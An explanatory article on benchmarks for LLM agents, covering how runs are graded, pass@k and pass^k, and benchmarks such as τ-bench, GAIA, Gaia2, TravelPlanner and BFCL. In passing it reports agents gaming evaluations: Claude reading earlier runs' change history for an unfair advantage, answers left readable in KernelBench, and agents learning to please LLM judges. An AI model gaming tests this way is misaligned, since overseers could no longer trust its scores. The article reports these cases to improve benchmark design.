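# Benchmarks for LLM agents: general tasks, specialist domains, teamwork and negotiation

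## What is an agent benchmark, and how does it score a run?

An agent benchmark is a standardized test for AI systems that carry out tasks step by step. The tester gives a language model a goal, some tools and a place to use them, such as a copy of a shop's website or a folder of program code. The model works through as many steps as it needs, and a grading procedure then scores the result. AI companies report these scores when they release models, and researchers use them to track progress across models. In 2021 a typical test was to write one short Python function. By 2026 the tasks included repairing large software projects, reproducing scientific papers and bargaining with other agents.

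### How an agent works

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when it is connected to a harness, which consists of the prompts, tools and control code around the model (many papers say "scaffold"). The harness sends the model its instructions and a description of each tool, such as a flight search or a command line. The model replies with either a message or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The harness executes the call, adds the result to the record of the run so far, and sends the whole record back to the model. This repeats until the model finishes or the run reaches a limit.

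A score therefore measures a model and its harness together, as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2026) lists separating the model's contribution from the harness's as an open problem in the field.

A question-and-answer test gives the model everything it needs in one prompt and compares one reply with a key. This format leaves out most of what an agent does. An agent has to act to get some of its information, such as a record in a database or a detail only the customer knows, and a mistake at step three changes what it sees at step four. Yehudai and colleagues point out that errors can't build up in Mind2Web, a set of recorded web sessions in which the agent predicts each next action, because a wrong prediction has no effect on the next page. In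 a live environment, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can never repair a mistake finishes a 50-step task only about 60% of the time. Real agents do repair some of their mistakes, which a single reply can't show either. The reply may also be false. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that reports a flight as booked, when success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

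### One run, from instruction to grade

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, includes a full transcript of a run by an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The environment is an invented airline whose database holds 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent gets the airline's policy and a list of tools for reading from and writing to the database. A second language model plays the customer, following a script that is not shown to the agent.

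In this script, a customer named Mia Li wants a one-way economy flight from New York to Seattle on May 20, leaving no earlier than 11 a.m. The customer prefers a direct flight but will accept one stop, and wants the cheapest option if there are several. The customer has three bags and doesn't want insurance. Payment should be with two travel certificates or, if the airline allows only one, with the larger certificate and a particular credit card. The script also bars the simulated customer from volunteering information.

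The agent asks for a user ID and the trip details, then looks up the account. It finds a gold membership, certificates worth $100 and $250, and two credit cards. A search for direct flights returns departures at 1 a.m. and 6 a.m. The customer mentions the 11 a.m. limit only when the agent offers these. A second search returns four routes through Atlanta, and the agent rules out the two that leave in the morning. The other two cost $255 and $261, and the customer takes the cheaper one. The customer then asks to use both certificates. Airline policy permits one per reservation, so the agent proposes the $250 certificate plus $5 on the card, waits for the customer to agree, and makes the booking. The run takes eleven actions, of which four are tool calls and seven are messages.

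The task includes a record of the one correct change to the database, which is to book these two flights for this passenger, with this split of the payment, three free bags and no insurance. The run's score is the product of two factors, each either 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain every piece of information the task requires, which matters more in other tasks, such as one where a shopper wants to know two refund amounts. This run scores 1. If the agent had booked the $261 route or charged for a single bag, it would have scored 0, the same as an agent that booked a flight to the wrong city.

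The grader does not check the steps the agent took, which is mostly an advantage, since different conversations can properly end in the same booking. But the policy also requires the customer's explicit consent before any change, and an agent that booked without asking would leave the database in the same state. Yao and colleagues concede that a score of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for a good run.

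### The parts of a benchmark

The airline example contains most of what an agent benchmark needs, starting with the tasks. Anthropic suggests that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on whether a run passed. Writing tasks that meet this standard takes work. Yao and colleagues ran every retail task more than 40 times and checked the ones on which the agent rarely or never succeeded, to make sure that each customer script allowed only one outcome. A reference solution, a known answer that passes the grader, shows that a task is possible. If a strong agent fails a task in all of 100 runs, Anthropic first suspects a fault in the task.

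The environment has to start each run in the same clean state. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the change history from earlier runs. The agent must also be unable to see the answers. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) turns such lessons into a checklist. One of its examples is KernelBench, a test of writing fast code for graphics chips, which left the correct results in the chip's memory, where a program could read them. Newer benchmarks are designed to keep agents away from the answers. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), agents try to beat published machine-learning results without access to the final test data. A separate agent computes the score, and a third checks the run for attempts to game it.

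Every run also needs limits. τ-bench stops an agent after 30 actions; other benchmarks cap the time, the money or the amount of text. The limit affects what the test measures, because a looser limit allows more searching and more second attempts. In 2024 a τ-bench retail task cost $0.38 for the agent and $0.23 for the simulated customer. About 96% of the agent's cost was for text the model read, mainly the policy and the tool descriptions. Yehudai and colleagues complain that evaluations often overlook cost, which can favor agents that are too expensive to use.

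A benchmark also has a grader and, ideally, a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. Without a human baseline, it is hard to tell whether a score of 40% means that the agent is weak or that most professionals would fail the tasks too. Human baselines are expensive, and many benchmarks lack them. *Automating ML for Science* compares its agents with the published results and with a simple tuning procedure, and names the lack of a human-researcher baseline as its main gap.

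Official guidance on this is recent. NIST, the US standards agency, released a first draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* for comment in early 2026. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI institutes, excludes agents from its own best-practice document because they raise extra problems, including reliability, harness design and the setup of the sealed-off computer the agent works in.

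### Graders and what they can miss

When the output is code, the grader usually runs it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) helped make this standard with HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. A unit test runs a piece of code on an input and checks the output. The older practice was to measure how closely a program's text resembled a reference answer, but the same function can be written in many ways, and Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often resembled the reference answer more closely than correct ones did. Unit tests miss errors that their author did not think to check for. Zhu and colleagues give the example of relu, a function that returns zero for negative numbers and returns positive numbers unchanged. If the tests use only negative numbers, a program that always outputs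 zero passes. Tests can also be too strict, for instance when they look for a file in a location that the task never mentioned.

A final-state check, like the airline's, compares the environment after the run with a target. It can miss skipped steps, such as getting consent, and it can fail an agent that reaches a good outcome the task's author did not foresee. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the official answer. When the right response is to refuse the request, the target is an unchanged database, so the check wrongly passes an agent that does nothing.

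Answer matching suits tasks that end in a short fact or number. The grader either compares the whole reply with the reference answer or checks that the reference answer appears in the reply. Comparing the whole reply can reject a correct answer because of its form. For example, one benchmark marked "96.12" wrong because the reference answer was 96.124991. Checking whether the reference answer appears in the reply can accept wrong answers. If the reference answer is "Paris", both "not Paris" and a list of every capital in Europe would pass.

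Reports, designs and advice have no single right answer, so testers write a rubric (a list of criteria), and a human or an LLM judge (a language model that grades) marks the work on each criterion. LLM judges are cheap enough to use on thousands of runs and can assess things that no test program can. But they give the same work different marks on different occasions, and an agent may learn to write what the judge marks highly. Anthropic recommends checking LLM judges regularly against human experts, using a separate judge for each criterion, and letting the judge answer "Unknown". The score also depends on how the marks are combined. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, lists one benchmark that gives credit only if a reply meets every criterion, and another, FrontierCode 2.0, in which one failed "blocking" check reduces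 the score to zero. An agent that meets nine out of ten criteria on every task would score 90% under partial credit and 0% under the all-or-nothing rule.

The last method avoids absolute marks. A judge sees the work of two agents on the same task and picks the better one, which people and models often find easier than giving a mark out of ten. Many such comparisons yield a ranking, usually through Elo, the rating system that chess players use. If agent A's rating exceeds agent B's by d points, the predicted chance that A wins is

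1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. After each comparison, the winner takes points from the loser in proportion to how surprising the result was. With a typical step size of 32, a win between equals moves 16 points, while a win by a 400-point favorite moves only 3. The final ratings depend on the order of the comparisons, so leaderboards often use the same win-probability formula to fit all the ratings at once to the full record of wins and losses.

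Elo ratings only compare agents with each other. Adding 200 points to every agent's rating would change no predictions, so the top-rated agent may still produce work that nobody could use. A single scale also can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. And a judge may prefer a better-looking document to a more accurate one. Artificial Analysis tries to limit this last problem in AA-Briefcase, a 91-task test of office work, by combining comparisons of task success according to a rubric, quality of analysis, and presentation.

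### One run or many: pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can pass a task once and fail it on the next try. Three measures account for this. pass@1 is the chance that a single run succeeds, and most leaderboards report it. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"), which τ-bench introduced, is the chance that all k runs succeed. Each is averaged over the benchmark's tasks.

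To estimate them, the tester runs a task n times, with n at least as large as k, and counts the successes, c. Now imagine drawing k of those n runs at random. There are C(n, k) possible draws, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Of these, C(n−c, k) contain only failures and C(c, k) contain only successes. Hence

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

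Suppose an agent succeeds in two runs out of four, and k is 2. Of the six possible pairs of runs, five include at least one success and one consists of two successes, so pass@2 is 5/6, or 83%, and pass^2 is 1/6, or 17%. Multiplying probabilities based on the observed 50% success rate would instead give 75% and 25%. Chen and colleagues warn against this shortcut for pass@k because it is biased. It effectively allows the same run to be drawn twice, so on average it makes pass@k too low and pass^k too high.

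Over just four runs, the same agent can look nearly perfect on one measure and rather unreliable on the other. If an agent has an 80% chance of success on each independent run, the chance that all four runs fail is 0.2^4, or 0.16%, so pass@4 is 99.8%. The chance that all four succeed is 0.8^4, so pass^4 is 41%.

An average score doesn't determine pass^k, however. Suppose a benchmark has two tasks, one that the agent always passes and one that it passes 60% of the time. The mean is again 80%, but pass^4 is 100% on the first task and 13% on the second, which averages to 56% instead of 41%. For a given mean, the more the failures cluster in particular tasks, the higher pass^k will be. GPT-4o, for example, passed 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single run. If it had had a 61% chance of passing each task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, but Yao and colleagues measured a little under 25%.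 So the agent was reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others, and a business could give it only the tasks it does reliably.

The best measure depends on what happens after the run. pass@k makes sense when there is a way to identify a successful run, such as a test suite. Chen and colleagues drew 100 programs per problem from one of their early coding models. Picking any program that passed the tests solved 77.5% of the problems. Picking the program to which the model gave the highest average probability solved 44.5%, and a single attempt solved 37.7%. A customer who needs a refund gets one conversation and has no test suite, so pass@1 and pass^k are the relevant measures in that case. All of these calculations assume that the runs are independent. If eight runs all crash because the test machine has too little memory, the failures share a single cause, which is the machine and not the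 agent.

### The kinds of benchmark

Yehudai and colleagues sort agent benchmarks into three groups. Some isolate one capability, such as planning, tool use, memory or self-correction. Others test one application: web browsing, software engineering, science or conversation with customers. The third group is for generalist agents and mixes many skills in one test. The survey also compares how eight well-known benchmarks are built. Seven let the agent's actions change the environment, but only τ-bench includes safety constraints. The table extends the survey's classification to medicine, games, teamwork and negotiation, which have no category of their own there.

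| Kind of benchmark | Environment | Usual grader | Ability it is meant to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step reasoning and planning | A written problem or a small world with fixed rules | Answer match, or a program that checks the plan against the rules | Finding the right steps and their order |
| Tool use | Databases and services behind function calls, often with a simulated customer | Final-state check, or a match against the expected calls | Picking the right tool, filling in its arguments, obeying a policy |
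| Web navigation and computer use | Copies of websites, the live web, or a virtual computer | Final-state check and answer match | Working through screens designed for people |
| Coding | A code repository or a command line | Unit tests, sometimes with a rubric | Changing software without breaking it |
| Scientific research | Papers, data and code | Tests, reproduced results or a rubric | Carrying out and improving research |
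| Medicine | Simulated patients and health records | Rubric, answer match or final-state check | Gathering facts and making clinical decisions |
| Games | A game engine, with or without opponents | Game score, win rate or Elo | Planning ahead and adapting to surprises |
| Whole jobs and long tasks | Office files, business software or a simulated company | Rubric, tests or pairwise comparison | Delivering finished professional work |
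| Teamwork | A shared task with other agents or people | Success of the group | Dividing work and sharing information |
| Negotiation between two agents | One counterpart with private interests | Value of the deal to each side | Reaching good terms, or walking away |
| Negotiation among many parties and in markets | Several agents under rules for offers and trades | Payoffs, profits or rate of agreement | Building coalitions, setting prices and competing |

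## How are multi-step reasoning and planning tested?

Planning means working out which steps lead to a goal and their order. Nearly every agent task requires some planning, so broad benchmarks measure it together with searching, reading and issuing correct commands. Narrower benchmarks give the model all the facts and check only the plan.

### AgentBench: eight environments and a relative score

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 models in eight interactive environments, at a time when most tests of language models were still written exams. Three environments involve code: a Linux command line, a set of databases, and a knowledge graph (a huge store of linked facts). Three are games: a card battle, a text-only house where the agent does chores such as putting a pan on the dining table, and puzzles in which it reconstructs a strange story from yes-or-no answers. The other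 two are online shopping and web browsing. A typical problem takes 5 to 35 turns, depending on the environment.

Each environment has its own measure, such as the share of tasks completed or the share of a puzzle's plot that the agent recovers. A plain average would mostly reflect the environments where scores run high, so Liu and colleagues divided a model's score in each environment by the average of all 27 models there, then averaged the eight ratios. OpenAI's GPT-4 recovered only 16.6% of the puzzle plots, but the average was 3.5%, so its ratio was 4.7. In the shop, it scored 61.1 and the average was 30.7, so its ratio was only 2.0. Its overall score was 4.01, about four times the average of the models tested in 2023, but the score doesn't show how many tasks it completed.

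Commercial models scored 2.15 on average and open models 0.51. The best open model, Code Llama 34B, scored 0.96, well below GPT-3.5's 2.32. Liu and colleagues saw this gap as evidence against recent claims that open models had caught up, although they lacked the computing power to test open models with more than 70 billion parameters.

Some failures had causes other than bad planning. In the household tasks, 64% of runs ended because the agent chose an action that wasn't on the allowed list. In the database tasks, 53% ended because the agent didn't follow the required format. The puzzles look more like a test of reasoning, since in more than 80% of those runs the agent ran out of turns.

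### GAIA: easy questions that take several steps

Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) designed *GAIA* around tasks on which people still easily beat the models. Its 466 questions require a few simple steps, such as searching the web, opening a spreadsheet or listening to a recording. Each question has one short answer, and the question writers had to make sure the answer was not already on the internet in plain text.

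One question asks for the actual enrollment of a clinical trial on the bacterium *H. pylori* in acne patients from January to May 2018, as listed on the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) website. Its author recorded eight steps: search for the NIH, open its site, search there for "h pylori acne", switch to clinical trials, open the matching result, check the dates, change to the tabular view, and scroll down to the enrollment figure. The answer is 90, and finding it took eight minutes. Each step is easy, but an agent that skips the date check might report the wrong trial.

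GAIA standardizes the format of each answer and checks whether it matches the correct one, so a lucky guess or a remembered answer counts as correct. GPT-4 solved some of the browsing questions without web access, mostly because it had memorized facts that the questions combine.

Mialon and colleagues sorted the questions into three levels by how many steps and tools people needed to answer them. Level 1 questions take roughly five steps at most, Level 2 questions five to ten, and Level 3 questions any number. The boundaries are loose. For example, the acne question counts as Level 1 even though it takes eight steps.

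| Share of answers correct | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4 with plugins, 2023 | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
| CustomGPT.ai's agent, June 2026 | 97.9% | 91.8% | 87.8% |

Overall, people scored 92% and GPT-4 scored 15%, even though the researchers picked its plugins by hand for each question. The human score is probably somewhat too high. Two new annotators tried every question, and a question counted as valid only if at least one of them agreed with its author. The human score covers only valid questions, so it could not have fallen below 50%.

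The 2026 row comes from the official *GAIA Leaderboard*, where this agent scored 93.4% overall on the test set, whose answers are private. The company's announcement, *CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness* (2026), reports 281 correct answers out of 301. The agent combines four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), an independent comparison on GAIA's 165 public validation questions, GPT-5 scored 62.8% with an open-source harness. The two sets of questions differ, but a gap of 30 points suggests that the harness and the combination of models matter a great deal. Claude Opus 4 led that comparison with 64.8% at a cost of $666, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 64.2% for $122. The project's website, Princeton University's *HAL*, has since paused adding new models.

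Choosing the best of several runs also raises scores. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026), by the company behind the agent Leni, regraded 803 of Leni's stored GAIA runs. Leni answered 75.2% of the validation questions correctly when only one run per question counted, and 83.0% when a question counted as correct if any of its runs succeeded. The official leaderboard lists an agent's best run over the whole test, which is a milder form of the same selection.

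GAIA is now close to saturation. The organizers have closed the leaderboard for the validation questions because it was "no longer informative". The answers to those questions are public, and an agent with a browser can find them. On the private test, some of the remaining errors may be due to flawed questions, since Mialon and colleagues concede that ambiguities remained after their checks. They also predicted that solving GAIA would be a milestone in AI research. Judged by their human baseline, agents have reached that milestone, at least in finding and combining facts. But GAIA has no tasks such as booking a meeting or posting a comment, because its designers didn't want test runs to spam real websites.

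### Gaia2: a phone that doesn't wait

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) moved the test from the web to a simulated phone, where agents can act without affecting real people. The phone has twelve apps, including email, chat, calendar, shopping and cabs, which the agent operates through 101 tools. Each copy of the phone holds several hundred thousand words of invented records about one person's life. The clock keeps running while the model thinks, so messages arrive and deadlines pass. Each of the 1,120 scenarios mainly tests one of seven abilities.

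| Ability | Example or condition | GPT-5, high effort | Claude 4 Sonnet, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Make every contact aged 24 or younger one year older | 69.2% | 62.1% |
| Search | Find the city where most of the user's friends live | 79.6% | 60.6% |
| Ambiguity | Ask for clarification when a request is unclear or impossible | 51.9% | 27.3% |
| Adaptability | Update the calendar if a friend suggests another time | 40.4% | 42.1% |
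| Time | Order a cab if no colleague replies within three minutes | 0.0% | 8.5% |
| Noise | Cope with failing tools and irrelevant messages | 35.4% | 31.2% |
| Agent2Agent | Work through other agents that control the apps | 17.9% | 32.5% |
| Overall | | 42.1% | 37.8% |

GPT-5 scored zero on deadlines mostly because it was too slow. When Froger and colleagues paused the clock while the model was thinking, its score rose to 34.4%. With the clock running and minimal thinking, it scored 5.2%, but its Execution score fell to 31.9%. The harness also adds to the difficulty because it allows only one tool call at a time, while some scenarios need several actions within a short time.

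The grader checks every action that changes something, not just the final state, and ignores actions that only read information. For each scenario, an annotator has recorded the smallest set of changes needed to complete the task, such as sending one email and moving one event. The agent must make each of these changes the right number of times. Details such as a contact's ID must match exactly. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an LLM judge checks free text, including its content, plausibility and tone. Steps that depend on each other must come in the right order, and timed steps must fall within a time window.

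*GAIA2*, the paper that presents the benchmark, explains that checking only the end state would not be enough, because an agent could destroy something, repair it, and still pass. On 450 runs that people had labeled, the action grader agreed with them 98% of the time, and 99% of the runs it passed deserved to pass. When an LLM judge graded alone, only 53% of the runs it passed deserved to pass. The action grader's strictness presumably has a drawback, since an agent that splits one message into two could fail even if the recipient learns the same thing.

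The scores are old for this field. In June 2026, Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* still had GPT-5 at the top with 42.1% and no entry later than September 2025, so it can't show how the models of late 2026 would do. Developers have also begun to train models on Gaia2. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* uses 458 of the 800 public scenarios for training and holds others back for testing. Developers who report future scores will need to say which scenarios the model was trained on.

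### Plans that must satisfy every constraint

A run in GAIA or Gaia2 can fail for many reasons besides a bad plan. PlanBench, which Valmeekam and colleagues published in 2023, removes most of these other causes by using classical planning puzzles with fixed rules. In one family of puzzles, a robot hand rearranges blocks and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. If block A sits on block B and the goal is to have B on A, a correct plan is to lift A, put it on the table, lift B, and put it on A. A checking program replays the plan and rejects it at the first illegal move, such as lifting B while A is still on it. Any legal plan that reaches the goal passes, so grading doesn't require a reference answer. Another version replaces the familiar words with arbitrary ones, which keeps the logic the same but makes remembered examples less useful.

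Natural Plan, from Zheng and colleagues in 2024, tests everyday planning problems such as routing a trip through several cities, meeting friends around a town, and finding a time when several people are free. The prompt includes the flights, travel times and calendars, so a poor search can't explain a wrong answer. Yehudai and colleagues also mention a 2026 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, which tests long plans against constraints that a program can verify. They concluded in July 2026 that even the best models struggle with long-horizon planning.

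TravelPlanner (Xie et al., 2024) also requires the agent to collect the facts, by searching a database of flights, restaurants and lodgings, before it writes a day-by-day itinerary. Hard constraints are those the user states, such as a budget, room type or cuisine. The benchmark also has eight commonsense constraints, which a sensible person would assume: every place must exist in the database, no detail may be missing, each activity must be in the city where the traveler is that day, the route must make sense, restaurants must not repeat, attractions must not repeat, the means of transport must be compatible, and the stay must meet the lodging's minimum number of nights.

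Suppose two people in Chicago want three days in Nashville for at most $800, with an apartment to themselves and one Mexican meal. The agent proposes this:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Driving there and back | $120 |
| Apartment, two nights at $200 | $400 |
| Meals, including one Mexican dinner | $250 |
| Total | $770 |

The plan meets all three hard constraints and seven of the eight commonsense ones. But the apartment has a three-night minimum, so the couple can't book it, and the itinerary fails. If the next cheapest apartment costs $230 a night, switching to it would raise the total to $830 and put the trip over budget. The agent would then have to change the meals too, while keeping the Mexican dinner. Fixing one constraint can violate another, so checking them one at a time isn't enough. Even if an agent met each of the eleven constraints 90% of the time, independently of the others,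 only 31% of its plans would pass.

Real results were far worse at first. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reports that GPT-4 produced a fully valid plan 0.6% of the time, and OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, about 10%. The best system it lists reached about 65% and used outside programs to verify and criticize the plan. All three results date from 2024.

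### Failures that recur across benchmarks

Albayaydh and colleagues looked for patterns in 27 papers covering 19 benchmarks. They listed more than sixty named types of error and grouped them into six clusters: wrong tool calls, broken plans, decline over long tasks, poor coordination between agents, unsafe actions, and faulty measurement.

Some failures recur across very different benchmarks. Agents lose track of the goal as the record of a run grows. TravelPlanner agents forget constraints they had already dealt with, and coding agents reread files and repeat calls that have failed. In one study, web agents completed 40–50% of short tasks but less than 10% when the same tasks came inside a longer history. When a request lacks a necessary detail, models tend to invent it instead of asking, both in tests of ordinary tool use and in simulations where a wrong guess could do serious harm. Good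 performance on the parts of a task also often doesn't carry over to the whole, as in the Nashville itinerary.

The synthesis is better evidence that these failures exist than that they are common. It included only benchmark papers with an error analysis, not those reporting only scores, so it was bound to find failures. Albayaydh and colleagues did not reproduce any of the experiments, and they call their work a narrative review rather than a systematic one. Only two of the papers focus on coordination, and only two on safety.

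Much of the evidence also comes from models from 2023 to 2025. The synthesis cites an early 2025 finding by the evaluator METR that agents completed less than 10% of tasks that take a skilled person more than about four hours. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models complete half of tasks, mostly in software, that are as long as 27 hours. METR had attributed the earlier gains mainly to better reliability and error recovery, so the claim that agents can't recover from an early mistake is probably the most outdated.

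The evidence that agents guess is somewhat more recent, since GPT-5 passed only about half of Gaia2's ambiguity scenarios in September 2025. A 2026 study cited by Albayaydh and colleagues found that ten leading agents did not reliably improve when given more time to think or more attempts. When they made several attempts, they often couldn't tell which had succeeded.

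## How is tool use tested?

An agent with a good plan can still fail by calling the wrong tool or entering the wrong date. Using tools takes several skills, and an agent can be good at some and bad at others. For example, a bank customer might ask what $2,000 will be worth after five years at 5% interest, and then want to open a savings account.

| Skill | Example of a mistake |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether to call a tool | Guessing the amount instead of calculating it |
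| Choosing the tool | Calling the loan calculator |
| Filling in its arguments | Entering the rate as 5 when the tool expects 0.05 |
| Using the result | Reporting the interest earned as the final balance |
| Keeping track of state | Opening the account twice |

The first three can go wrong in a single call, and the earliest tests concentrated on them.

### Checking a single call

ToolBench, an early benchmark that Qin and colleagues published in 2024 as part of the ToolLLM project, covered more than 16,000 real APIs (interfaces through which one program uses another). According to *TinyLLM* (2025), a study of tool use by small models, ToolBench's main contribution was a large body of training data. Because outside services change and go offline, an agent's score could vary for reasons unrelated to the agent. A later version, StableToolBench, simulates the services instead.

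The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which Patil and colleagues (2025) describe in a paper of the same name, mostly avoids this problem because many of its tests don't run the tool at all. The model receives a request and a description of the available tools, and the grader compares its call with the correct one. For the savings question, the correct call might be:

`compound_interest(principal=2000, rate=0.05, years=5)`

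The grader converts each call into an abstract syntax tree, which represents the structure of code, because the same call can be written in several ways and comparing the text character by character would be too strict. The function name is at the top of the tree, and each argument is a branch with a name and a value. According to *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026), the comparison tolerates differences in order and formatting but is strict about types. A call with the years listed first passes. A call with `rate=5` fails because the value is wrong, and one with `years="five"` fails because the tool expects a number.

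The test cases roughly separate the skills. "Simple" cases offer one tool, so the difficulty is in getting the arguments right. "Multiple" cases offer several tools, one of which is right, and "parallel" cases require several calls at once. In "irrelevance" cases, no tool fits the request, and the model passes by not calling any.

The leaderboard has had four versions. The first used cases written by experts, in Python, Java, JavaScript and SQL. The second added requests contributed by users, which are often more ambiguous. The third added 1,000 multi-turn conversations, for a total of 4,951 cases. Different sequences of calls can have the same effect, so in these conversations the grader runs the calls and compares the system's state after every turn, as *LoopTool* (2025) describes. The fourth, which the Gorilla project at Berkeley announced in July 2025, added web search, memory management,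 and a check on whether changes in format cause the model to make errors.

Each version has moved the test further from single calls. In version 4, according to *Occamy-1.0* (2026), multi-turn conversations count for 30% of the overall score and the new agentic tasks for 40%. The other 30% is for single calls, split equally between the expert-written cases, the user-contributed cases and irrelevance. LLM Reference, a website that collects benchmark results, lists a top score of 77.5%, from April 2026, so version 4 was not yet saturated. Even with full marks on single calls, a model must average at least 68% on the multi-turn and agentic parts to reach that score.

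*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) points out that BFCL leaves out company policy. A call can be correctly formed and still be one the agent shouldn't make.

### When a helpful answer breaks policy

τ-bench, the customer-service test from which the airline booking of Mia Li came, is built around this problem. Its 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks all work like that booking, with a simulated customer, a written company policy, and a grade based mainly on the final state of the database. The customer sees only the agent's messages, never its tool calls.

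The tools enforce some of the rules. If an agent tries to charge a credit card that isn't in the customer's profile, it gets an error. Other rules are written only in the policy, as they might be for a human employee.

In one example from Yao and colleagues, a customer wants to change a basic economy flight. The agent has a tool that can make the change, but the airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy flights and warns that the tool doesn't check for this. An agent that makes the change scores 0, even though the customer gets what they wanted, because the database now contains a change that the airline forbids.

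The right response is to refuse and to suggest canceling the ticket and booking a new one. A basic economy passenger can cancel within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline has canceled the flight. Otherwise the passenger needs travel insurance and a reason it covers, such as illness or bad weather. Membership status makes no difference. So before canceling the ticket, the agent has to find out when the customer booked, whether they bought insurance and why they want to cancel.

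Even this policy has a gap. It lets basic economy passengers pay for a higher cabin and, read literally, doesn't prevent them from then changing the flight. Claude Opus 4.5 lost credit on the successor benchmark for using this kind of loophole.

Yao and colleagues removed the policy from the agent's instructions to find out how much agents relied on it. GPT-4o's airline score fell from 33% to 11%, but its retail score fell only from 61% to 57%. The retail rules are close to common sense, so a good retail score is weak evidence that an agent can follow an unfamiliar policy.

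They also examined one GPT-4o run on each retail task. Forty of the 115 runs failed, four of them because of a fault in the customer's script. Of the other 36, about 55% involved a wrong argument or wrong information, 25% a wrong decision, and 19% a request that the agent only partly completed. In one run, a customer wanted to exchange two items. The policy allows only one exchange per order and requires agents to get the full list of items first. The agent exchanged the first item right away, so it could not exchange the second.

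### How reliable is a simulated customer?

In the failed exchange, the simulated customer agreed to the first step because it didn't know the rule. A real customer might have done the same. Other errors occur only because the customer is simulated, such as when it contradicts its own script.

In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) measured how often the simulated customer makes errors. Annotators reviewed 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer, and found customer errors in 47% of the airline conversations and 40% of the retail ones. Most of the errors were harmless, but 13% of the airline conversations and 12% of the retail ones contained an error that made the task impossible, even for an agent that made no mistakes.

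According to *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on Princeton's HAL website, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. HAL offers a set with only the remaining 26. Each of these is worth almost four percentage points, so a small lead on that set means little.

### τ² and τ³: customers who act, documents and phone calls

In τ-bench, the customer can only talk. τ²-bench, from June 2025, adds a telecom company whose customers also have tools. If a customer has no mobile data while traveling, the cause may be a roaming setting in the company's system, which the agent can change, or airplane mode, which only the customer can switch off. The agent has to find the problem and guide the customer through any steps it can't do itself. The grader checks whether the phone ends up working.

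Barres and colleagues generated the telecom tasks by combining small faults, each with a known fix and a test for whether it has been fixed. This gave 2,285 possible tasks, from which they selected 114. They gave some customers a persona, such as a retired librarian who is flustered by technical terms. Because the simulated phone determines what the customer can see and do, the customer makes fewer mistakes. The customer made errors in 16% of telecom conversations, and in only 6% did an error make the task impossible.

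The tasks were hard for the agents of the time. GPT-4.1 scored 74% on retail and 56% on airline, but 34% on telecom. When the agent also controlled the customer's phone, telecom scores rose by 18 points for GPT-4.1 and 25 points for OpenAI's o4-mini. Barres and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of guiding another person. Some of it may instead come from a written summary of the problem and the criteria for success, which the agent received only in the version without a customer.

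Sierra, the company behind the series, released τ³-bench in March 2026. It corrects many of the older tasks and adds two new tests.

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests agents at a bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents. An agent starts with 14 tools and can use another 51 only if it finds them mentioned in the documents. The average task requires nine to ten tool calls and information from about 19 documents. For instance, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the rules for that card and its recent transactions require the agent to cancel it instead. The best agent, based on GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the tasks, and no agent completed more than 13.4% of them in all four attempts. When the researchers gave agents exactly the documents they needed, the best score rose only to 39.7%, so most of the difficulty lay in applying the rules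 rather than finding them.

The second new test moves the older tasks to the telephone. The simulated callers have accents, background noise and bad connections, and they interrupt. Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Voice*, found that voice agents completed 31–51% of tasks with clean audio and 26–38% under realistic conditions, while GPT-5 completed 85% in text. Much of that gap comes from GPT-5 having time to reason before answering, since text models without reasoning scored about 54%, according to Sierra's announcement. The rest often comes from small mishearings. If the agent gets one letter of a name or email address wrong, it can't verify the caller's identity, and everything after that fails.

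| Test | Tasks | What is new | Score at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, 2024 | 115 retail, 50 airline | A simulated customer and a written policy | GPT-4o: 61% retail, 35% airline |
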